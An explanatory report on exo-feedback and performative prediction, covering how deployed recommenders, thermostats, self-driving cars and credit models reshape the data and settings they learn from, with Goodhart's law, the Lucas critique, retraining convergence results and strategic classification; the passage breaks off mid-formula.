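# Exo-feedback: how people and other agents respond to a learning system and change the problem it faces

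## What exo-feedback is and where the idea comes from

Exo-feedback, short for exogenous feedback, is a change that a learning system causes in the setting where it operates, through channels its designers left out of the learning problem. For example, a video site may use an algorithm that learns which videos keep people watching. Video makers notice what the site recommends and make more of it. The algorithm then has to work with videos unlike those it learned from, even though its designers never set out to influence what people film.

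*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "exo-feedback". The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley published it as a white paper for policymakers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. Economists had encountered the phenomenon in the 1970s, when central banks began to base policy on statistical relationships that then stopped holding. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied a closely related phenomenon, performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts.

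### Reinforcement learning and retrained models

In reinforcement learning an agent, usually a program, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The state is a description of the environment so full that, for anyone who knows it and the next action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Training searches for the policy that collects the largest total reward,

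$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that count. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards whenever it is below 1.

The specification consists of the states, observations, actions and rewards that the designer chooses. The domain is the part of the real world in which people use the system, including everything the specification omits. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an imaginary video app. Its action is to pick the next video, its observations are the videos a user has watched or skipped, and its reward is total watch time. A policy tuned only for the next video would keep serving the user's favourite topic, while a policy with a longer horizon could vary the topics before the user got bored. The specification leaves out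 the people who make the videos.

The large social media platforms of 2022 mostly used a simpler method, supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a label, such as whether a user will click. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) treats this as a special case of reinforcement learning, with accuracy as the reward and a horizon of one step. The resemblance is closer when a company repeatedly refits its model on the data the last version produced and deploys the result. In an appendix to the white paper, the population that generates the data is the state, the model's parameters are the action, the retraining procedure is the policy, and accuracy on the data that follow is the reward. Suppose a celebrity's face in a thumbnail predicts clicks. Once a recommender relies on that pattern, makers of poor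 videos put celebrities in their thumbnails, the pattern weakens, and the next model learns from the weakened pattern.

Two terms from game theory help to describe such reactions. An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. Suppose 2,000 people drive to work by one of two routes. The bypass always takes 30 minutes, and the main road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it. With 500 cars on the main road the trip takes 20 minutes, and the best response of any single driver on the bypass is to switch. If a navigation app trained on those mornings sends all 2,000 down the main road, the trip takes 50 minutes. The app's forecast of 20 minutes was accurate for the traffic it had learned from, but its directions changed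 that traffic. In equilibrium 1,000 cars use the main road and both routes take 30 minutes. That is worse than the average of 27.5 minutes when 500 cars used the main road, so an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Gilbert and colleagues describe a real version of the problem in Los Gatos, California, where they trace congestion on suburban roads partly to routing algorithms that predicted a short cut which could not carry the extra cars.

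### The thermostat and the three kinds of feedback

An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off under rules that an engineer fixed in advance. Gilbert and colleagues call this control feedback, in which a system chooses each action based on what it currently observes and its rules don't change.

A smart thermostat also changes its own rules. It can record how steadily it held the target temperature and adjust how quickly it fires the furnace. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a thermostat that heats more aggressively in winter. When the results of past actions change the policy in this way, it is called behavioural feedback. This distinguishes reinforcement learning from classical control engineering, where a person sets the parameters.

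The household, meanwhile, adjusts to the new heating. Lambert and colleagues describe occupants who change their clothes and daily habits, and other appliances that draw more electricity because the rooms are warmer. These changes can in turn affect the temperature that the thermostat measures, creating a feedback loop much slower than the one between sensor and furnace. On a larger scale, Gilbert and colleagues suggest, smart thermostats could shift people's idea of a comfortable home and change the electrical load of whole towns and regions. These effects are exo-feedback, and a specification that consists of a temperature reading, a furnace switch and a target leaves them out.

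The same event can count as exo-feedback or as ordinary control feedback, depending on what the designer has specified. A model that only predicts clicks cannot represent a viewer getting bored, so boredom reaches it as exo-feedback, and engineers compensate by adding rules by hand that favour novelty or variety. A recommender with a longer horizon and a record of viewing history could treat boredom as control feedback. Designers can bring some responses inside the system by widening the specification in this way. Gilbert and colleagues are wary of this remedy, because a recommender that can predict when a user is about to log off can also learn to prevent it, and its designers may be unable to tell content that people value from content that hooks them.

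### Why "exogenous", when the system causes the shift

Exogenous here means outside the specification, whereas most machine learning researchers would take it to mean outside the system's influence. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) follows the usual convention in reinforcement learning and uses the word only for the part of the state, such as demand or prices, that evolves independently of the agent's actions. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) call a shift endogenous if the model causes it and exogenous if it arises independently of the model, so what the white paper calls exo-feedback would be an endogenous shift in their terms.

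Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, such as one produced by a hard winter or a recession. Gilbert and colleagues regard exo-feedback as the richer concept because it includes the cause of the shift, which is the interaction between the deployed system and its surroundings. The cause matters when someone tries to repair the model. After a recession, a lender can refit its credit model and expect the new version to work until the economy changes again. But if borrowers changed their behaviour because of the model, refitting gives them a new model to react to. Real data usually contain both effects. Lee and Zrnic represent each round of data as a weighted mixture of a response to the deployed model and a drift that would have happened anyway. It is hard to tell how much the model caused from the mixture alone.

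The term's originators have not used it entirely consistently. Lambert's short summary of the project, *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes exo-feedback as the effect of an optimised environment on systems outside the chosen domain. That definition would include side effects such as pollution that never affects the system's own data. The narrower sense, a shift in the domain where the system keeps operating, fits the word "feedback" better.

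### Strategic responses, drift and changes of rules

Even in its narrower sense, the term covers processes that have little in common. Some are strategic responses, in which people or firms change what they do to get a better result from the system. For example, an editor might rewrite headlines as clickbait because a news recommender rewards clicks, or a YouTube creator might turn to outrage and conspiracy. Others are unplanned drift, as when habits and expectations in the heated house change without anyone deciding to influence the thermostat.

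Institutions can also change the rules of the domain to suit the system. Gilbert and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. A designer may simplify the learning problem by letting a car at a four-way stop consider only its distance from other vehicles and ignore horns, hand gestures and pedestrians' glances. If such cars come to dominate a city, its authorities will feel pressure to redesign the streets around what the cars can detect. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who proposed that developers work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate". It also recalls how pedestrians largely gave up the streets to cars and jaywalking became an offence. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk regulatory capture and classify it as control feedback, because it starts from what the car takes in, but the altered streets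 also meet their definition of exo-feedback.

The rest of this report deals mainly with strategic responses and changes of rules. In both, someone notices the system and decides what to do about it, so we can ask what they stood to gain and whether a designer could have worked that out beforehand. Drift involves no such decision and is harder to distinguish from trends that were already under way.

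### Agents that learn to anticipate each other

The agents that respond to a learning system may be learning systems themselves. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers train several agents in one environment to cooperate, compete or operate side by side. Gilbert and colleagues list "training multiple agents" as one of four design choices that carry risks, and link it to exogenous feedback and Goodhart's law. They use Goodhart's law to mean that an attempt to control a metric may backfire once others learn to respond to it strategically.

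The argument starts with an agent that trains alone and treats other agents as a passive part of the environment. When those agents adapt after deployment, the environment drifts in ways the policy cannot handle. If the agent instead trains alongside other learning agents, it encounters their adaptations during training, and the reward favours policies that account for them. By training it this way, designers turn what would otherwise be exo-feedback into behavioural feedback.

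Gilbert and colleagues see danger as well as promise in this, since agents may adjust to each other before any human regulator can step in. They cite the 2010 stock market flash crash as a forerunner. Their argument also has a limit, which they leave largely implicit, because agents learn to anticipate only the agents they trained with. Cyclists, human drivers and rival fleets enter the training only as the designers have simulated them, so exo-feedback remains wherever the real ones behave differently. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document how far each agent can take account of the others' policies, but concede that no existing theory makes this possible.

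Their illustration is a road with self-driving cars, shown in one drawing fitting into the existing flow of traffic and in another redefining that flow to suit their own objective, which changes the environment for everybody. Lambert and colleagues suggest that if most vehicles are autonomous and learn to minimise travel time, they could crowd out the remaining human drivers and upset the customs by which people share a road. The white paper adds some more ordinary mechanisms. A car with too short a planning horizon may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign, which makes the drivers around it defensive. A car that has learned an extremely cautious policy may never hit anything and still destabilise traffic at a junction. These are all thought experiments, unsupported by simulations or road measurements, and they don't show how large the effect would be or what share of self-driving cars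 would produce it.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's law, which the white paper invokes, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. An earlier Bank of England study had judged equations of this type good enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", a finding that Hacche re-examined with newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other disturbances might explain some of this, but that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any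 observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when authorities use it for control. He based the remark on a few observations and offered no theory of why the collapse happens. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, reads it as a point about institutions, that a regularity may be genuine yet depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. The name now covers much more, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which heavy optimisation of a metric goes wrong.

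The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model, $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$, predicts the next state of the economy from the current state $y_t$, the policy $x_t$, random shocks $\varepsilon_t$ and a set of fitted numbers $\theta$. To compare policies, economists varied $x$ and held $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises the behaviour of households and firms, who act on what they expect policy to be, so $\theta$ changes when the policy rule changes. Lucas showed how large the effect can be with the example of an investment tax credit. Earlier estimates had treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to lapse has a reason to make purchases before it does. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated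 that switching it on would raise firms' desired capital by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. This figure assumes that firms adjust within a year, and Lucas expected a somewhat smaller one under realistic delays.

Lucas also explained why forecasters could overlook the problem. They often refitted their equations and adjusted them to correct for recent errors, which kept predictions for the next few quarters accurate even as behaviour changed. A company that retrains its model every week is in much the same position. Its model can be accurate on last week's data even if people adapt to every release, and that accuracy doesn't show what would happen if the company released a substantially different model.

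### Two claims about avoiding and predicting it

The writers who named exo-feedback argue that designers cannot fully control it. Gilbert and colleagues call it "fundamentally unavoidable in practice" because, they say, a designer often cannot fit all the dynamics of a domain into a planning horizon and a reward function. Lambert and colleagues call it "by definition difficult for a designer to predict". Simulations, experiments with people and field data can test both claims.

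The argument that exo-feedback is unavoidable is persuasive, but it establishes only that some response will fall outside the specification, and that response might be too weak to matter. The claim about prediction is more doubtful because it does not follow from the definition, which only places exo-feedback outside the specification. A designer may foresee a response clearly and still leave it out because it would take too much work to model.

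Lucas thought that whether people's response to a policy can be forecast depends on how the policy is made. When a policy follows a stable rule that everyone understands, the people subject to it and an outside observer have the same expectations, and the observer has some hope of estimating the response from past data. When policy changes through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually and react unsystematically, and Lucas thought no model could forecast the result. A platform that keeps its ranking rules secret and revises them often is much closer to the second case.

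## Theory: a model that changes its own data

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, was more pessimistic than Lucas. In 1928 he argued that economists could not forecast an economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with this argument. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. This influence can help make the prediction true or make it false. A video that a site expects to be popular gets a prominent place and therefore more clicks, while a road that an app expects to be clear fills up with cars.

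In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on prices) and Herbert Simon (on elections) replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast $\hat{y}$ of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then receives the share $R(\hat{y})$. The forecast is correct if $R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}$. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the graph of $R$ runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the graph must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. In an invented example, some supporters stay home when their candidate looks safe, so that $R(\hat{y}) = 0.6 - 0.2\hat{y}$. A forecast of 60% would then produce a vote of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would produce 50%.

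This proves that a correct forecast exists, but a pollster who doesn't know $R$ still has to find it. The proof also covers only a single number, whereas a recommender or a credit model makes a separate prediction for each person or item.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They describe a model by its parameters $\theta$ and define a distribution map, which assigns each $\theta$ the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that appear once someone deploys that model. For a bank, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would describe its applicants' finances and repayment records under the scoring rule $\theta$, including the defaults the bank causes by charging risky applicants more and anything applicants do to improve their scores.

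A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data produced by releasing it, so refitting on those data returns the same model. A company can check for stability by collecting fresh data after release, refitting and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the company would need to know what data every other model would have produced, and it only sees the data for models it has released.

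The map applies regardless of why the data change, so it can represent both drivers choosing a road and applicants gaming a score. But it requires that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. It therefore cannot represent a case where a city rebuilds its junctions to suit self-driving cars, because the junctions stay rebuilt after the cars' software changes.

### A recommender and its creators

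In an illustrative example, a recommender gives weight $\theta$ to one kind of content, such as cookery videos, and creators respond by supplying an amount $z = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$. The platform's gain is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$. The first term is the viewing it gets from promoting the available supply, and the second is the growing loss from crowding out other content. Engineers who treat the supply as fixed maximize the gain by setting $\theta = z$, so each retraining sets the weight equal to the latest supply.

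With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, retraining from a weight of 0 goes as follows.

| Weight $\theta$ | Supply once creators respond | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | 0.859 |
| 1.3125 | 1.328 | 0.882 |
| 4/3 (stable) | 1.333 | 0.889 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | 1 |

Retraining settles at a weight of 4/3. Engineers who anticipate how supply responds to the weight would instead maximise $\theta(1 + 0.25\theta) - \theta^2/2$ and choose a weight of 2, which brings a higher gain and more cookery videos. That choice isn't stable, because retraining on the resulting supply of 1.5 would cut the weight to 1.5, and further retraining would lead back to 4/3.

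For other values of $\varepsilon$ below one half, the stable weight is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal weight is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Perdomo and colleagues obtain the same two formulas, multiplied by a constant, for a coin whose odds shift further in the direction the model forecasts. Their optimal forecast is further from even odds than the stable one, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

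### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. It uses three numbers.

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move. If two models differ by some distance in their parameters, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift of the data points that turns one set into the other.
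- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. A large $\gamma$ means a steep-sided valley with a clear lowest point. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which has the same symbol.)
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and in particular how much it changes when a data point moves by one unit.

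Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The proof compares two models that a company might deploy. If they are a distance $d$ apart, their data are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two sets of data. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, this change in slope can move the lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. The distance between the two retrained models is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the distance between the original two. Because that factor is less than 1, retraining is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it leads to a single fixed point. After $k$ rounds, the distance to the fixed point is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the initial distance.

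In the recommender example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the factor is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the distance from the stable weight falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, from 1.333 to 0.333, then 0.083, then 0.021.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in $\theta$, retraining can jump between the two ends of the permitted range forever, however weak the response is. The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

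In practice, $\varepsilon$ also poses a difficulty because it measures the response to a change in the model's parameters, which the public rarely sees. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that people usually react to a model's predictions, and they describe variants of the theory in which two models that behave identically produce identical data. They also know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world. Researchers instead invent the whole map or add an invented response to a real data set. These experiments can't establish whether real responses are weak enough to meet the theorem's condition for retraining to settle.

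### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a possible replacement, and write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on the data that $\phi$ produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

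Learning lowers the first term by fitting the existing data, while steering lowers the term in brackets by moving the data to where the loss is smaller.

Suppose the recommender has settled at its stable weight of 4/3, and engineers consider raising it to 2. With the existing supply of videos, the change would cut the gain from 0.889 to 0.667, so they would reject it if they tested it on past data. But creators would then raise the supply from 1.333 to 1.5. This would add 0.333 and bring the gain to 1, an improvement that comes entirely from steering.

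The gain measures what the platform wants, so it doesn't settle whether the platform should steer people this way. The formula leaves out whether viewers asked for more cookery videos and whether creators are better off making them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with market power, since only a platform that people depend on can change their behavior very much. They also compare stable models to echo chambers. The data at a stable point never give a reason to change the model, even though another model may have a much smaller loss.

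If the response is weak, ignoring it does little harm. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes as the data move. If the platform caps its weight at 2, $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 1. The actual gap, between 4/3 and 2, is 0.67.

The gap can be far larger, even at response strengths where retraining still converges. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and no cap, retraining settles at a weight of 2.5. The gain after creators respond is $\theta + 0.1\theta^2$, which keeps growing as the weight rises, so a platform that anticipates the response has a reason to promote cookery videos without limit. Perdomo and colleagues show that this can happen in general below the threshold, because the performative risk may have no minimum even if the ordinary loss has one. A platform may therefore have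 much to gain from steering creators even when retraining converges smoothly.

To find the optimum, a company has to release models partly to see what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that needs fewer trials. Each release produces a new dataset, and the company can calculate how well any other model would have done on it. The only uncertainty left is how the data would shift if the company released that other model, and the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits that shift. The method still experiments on users, and it requires an estimate of $\varepsilon$ in advance.

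### When the response is strong

With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, retraining from 0 gives weights of 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and they keep growing. The engineers might not notice anything wrong, because the gain also rises, from 0 to 1.7 and then 5.59. In practice, creators would run out of time or the platform would impose a cap, and retraining would push the weight up to the cap and stop there.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when simple retraining fails to find a stable model, no other efficient method is likely to work in general. The retraining theorem applies only when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. Just above 1, finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists have looked for a fast algorithm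 for that problem for decades and doubt that one exists.

The strength at which the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. For an error of 0.001 on the scale Anagnostides and colleagues use, hard cases exist at a ratio of about 1.07. They also give an efficient algorithm for a narrow band of ratios just above 1, so the problem doesn't become hard at exactly the point where retraining fails. They separately prove that any method that learns about the response only by refitting models needs, in the worst case, a number of refits that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

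Finding a stable point can be hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters, as in the recommender example but with many weights instead of one. The difficulty comes from combining many interacting weights with limits on their values. Without those limits, someone who knew how the data respond to the parameters could find the stable point by solving a set of linear equations. Hardness in the worst case doesn't mean that a typical recommender is hard to stabilise.

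Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, identifies a large class of strong responses under which retraining can still converge. In Hardt's model, the time people spend on a video is the sum of a stable part, such as the quality of the video, and a multiple of the site's own prediction, because the site shows videos with high predictions more prominently. However large the multiple is, retraining converges if the engineers add a sufficiently large penalty on large predictions (regularisation). In the recommender example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, subtracting a further $\theta^2/2$ from the gain makes the sequence of weights 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and so on, converging to 1.25.

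The drawback of the penalty is that the result is stable for the penalised problem and not for the original one. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that heavy regularisation may remove the equilibria that mattered. Hardt answers that the penalised predictions are wrong in scale but keep the right proportions, so a video with twice the quality still gets twice the prediction. That holds if the feedback is equally strong for all videos. If it is stronger for popular genres than for obscure ones, the proportions change too.

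Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of the response from two rounds of retraining. In the recommender example, the weights go from 0 to 1 and then to 2.2. The second step is 1.2 times as large as the first, which is the value of $\varepsilon$. This method works even while retraining diverges. If the response is proportional and unchanging, a company can learn it from its own release history, which qualifies Lambert and colleagues' claim that exo-feedback is hard to predict.

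Most companies couldn't rely on such a clean record. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is really 0.25, but cooking becomes more fashionable for unrelated reasons and the basic supply rises from 1 to 1.1 between the two rounds. The weights then go from 0 to 1 to 1.35, and the calculation gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.35. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails without further assumptions when the environment varies over time. Lee and Zrnic describe this same mixture of response and drift.

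Another way to extend the range of retraining is to keep old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta, Mofakhami et al., 2024) describes a method that fits each model on combined data from several earlier releases. The paper proves that this method converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining, and it also converged faster in the paper's tests. The recommender example suggests why. Suppose creators avoid a crowded category, so the supply is $1 - 1.2\theta$. Ordinary retraining then swings between too much and too little by growing amounts. If the engineers average the data from the last two rounds, the swings die out and the weight settles at about 0.45. The same averaging doesn't help if the supply is $1 + 1.2\theta$, because every round then pushes the weight in the same direction.

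### Accurate predictions can be poor ones

Many organisations act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. A school may offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can produce a large change in the outcome. The sensitivity is then infinite and the retraining theorem doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

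A company can draw a model at random from a collection each time it deploys one, instead of committing to a single model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that standard algorithms for learning from a stream of data produce a collection that is stable on average, with no assumption about how the data respond. This is compatible with the hardness result, which concerns a single stable model.

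*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) had already used randomisation to answer Morgenstern. Perdomo assumes that predictions influence outcomes but don't change people's recorded characteristics, as when a doctor's forecast of heart disease affects a patient's treatment but not the patient's age or smoking history. Under that assumption, an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, both overall and within each of a large collection of groups chosen in advance. It needs about as many examples as it would if predictions had no effect. The algorithm works even if outcomes respond discontinuously to predictions, and it doesn't need to know how they respond.

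Perdomo then shows that such predictions can be nearly useless. Suppose an event happens with probability $p + 0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and with probability $p - 0.01$ if the forecast is above 0.5. No fixed forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be correct on average, and nobody could refute the forecasts by comparing them with what happened. But because the forecasts are always close to 0.5, their average squared error is about 0.25, almost the worst possible. A forecaster who always announced 0 would be wrong by one percentage point but would have an average squared error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

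So Morgenstern was wrong that performative predictions cannot be accurate, at least in this setting, but accuracy is a weak requirement. Minimizing squared error isn't a satisfactory goal either, because a forecaster scores equally well by making an event, such as a student's graduation, almost certain or almost impossible. Perdomo suggests choosing a loss that also reflects which outcomes people want. Steering then becomes an explicit aim, and someone has to decide which outcomes to steer toward.

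### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where a policy can change both the rewards and how one state leads to another. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates, and performatively optimal if it collects the most reward once the environment has responded.

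Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ gives $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives $\tfrac12$ each time. Choosing $a$ a quarter of the time gives $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$ on average, because choosing $a$ more often raises the reward for $b$. A learner that treats the rewards as fixed has no reason to try this, since $a$ never gives a higher reward than $b$.

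Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for a penalised version of the problem, provided that the penalty is large enough. The required size is

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-d)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transitions between states, and $d$ is the discount factor. For a tiny problem with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ must be almost two million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would swamp the goal that the designer cares about.

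The formula is probably far too conservative. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a small grid, where a learner guided a figure towards a goal and simulated followers could override its moves for a penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to settle when the followers reacted very abruptly to small differences between policies. With smoother reactions, it settled once $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster. The results agree with the theorem, but a programmed rule determined the followers' reactions, so the experiment can't show how abruptly people react.

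*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the convergence result to problems with very many states, assuming that a limited set of features describes the rewards and transitions. Like most of the early work, it relies on retraining towards a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, compares the rewards after the environment has responded, and moves in the direction that did better. Outside a simulator, each trial would mean deploying another policy on real people. The guarantee also requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every state comes up often enough, and that a penalty outweighs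 the environmental shift.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how much still holds if the environment can respond in any way. Random mixtures of policies solve the problem for ordinary predictions, but only part of it in reinforcement learning. An algorithm can always find a mixture that is locally stable, meaning that no small adjustment to the policies would help. But Mandal constructs a case in which no mixture is globally stable, because some quite different policy would always do better in the environments the mixture creates.

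The reason is that the local test weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, while the global test weights it by how often the alternative policy would. If the alternative leads to states that the current policy rarely visits, its advantages there have little effect on the local test. Mandal recovers global stability up to an error that grows with how far the policy can shift the transitions between states. Some error of this kind is unavoidable when the learner sees the environment only along the paths its own policies take.

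### Slow responses and how often to redeploy

The basic theory assumes that people have finished responding before anyone collects new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new set of directions, whereas loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank rewards. An engineer who measures too early will underestimate the response. Suppose that creators in the recommender example move only halfway towards their new supply each week. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, raising the weight from 0 to 1 brings the supply to 1.125 after a week, and Hardt's calculation would give a response strength of 0.125, half the true value.

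Brown and colleagues, as described by Kehrenberg and colleagues, represent delay by letting the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model. They call this rule a transition map, and they call theoretical models that use it stateful. A stable outcome then requires that the model is the best one for the current data and that the data have stopped changing. The appendix to the white paper by Gilbert and colleagues has a similar setup, in which the population is the state and the choice of model is the action.

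Brown and colleagues define the best long-term model as the one with the lowest loss after the population has fully adapted to it. This definition makes sense only if the population ends up in the same place wherever it started. That may be true when people can unlearn their habits, but it is not true when streets have been rebuilt or firms have closed, so even the stateful theory leaves out many of the changes to the rules that count as exo-feedback.

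A company also has to decide how often to release an updated model. It could release one after every new data point, which researchers call greedy deployment, or collect a larger batch first, which they call lazy deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that both converge to the stable model under the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, with some further assumptions about noise. To cut the expected squared distance from the stable model by a factor of 100, a company using greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many data points and releases. With lazy deployment, if the batches grow with the square of the number of releases so far, it needs about 1,000 times as many data points but only ten times as many releases.

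Greedy deployment works well if the response is weak, since the data hardly change between releases. If the response is stronger, lazy deployment converges faster, because it fits each model properly to one set of data before the next release changes them. Waiting also helps if people adapt slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank and colleagues, 2024) studies policies whose environment depends partly on its own past. Its algorithm deploys the same policy several times before retraining, to give the environment time to respond, and reaches a stable policy sooner. How long a company should wait depends on how quickly people notice a new model and find it worthwhile to change what they do.

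## Theory: people who adapt to a decision rule

The distribution map describes how data change after a release, but not why. The theory of strategic classification derives the change from people's incentives. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the theory with a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school that selected pupils by the number of books at home might admit good pupils at first. But books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

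In the model, a decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their recorded features. Each person can change those features at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the cheapest change that would secure it. A person with features $x$ therefore moves to

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,[f(x') - c(x,x')],$$

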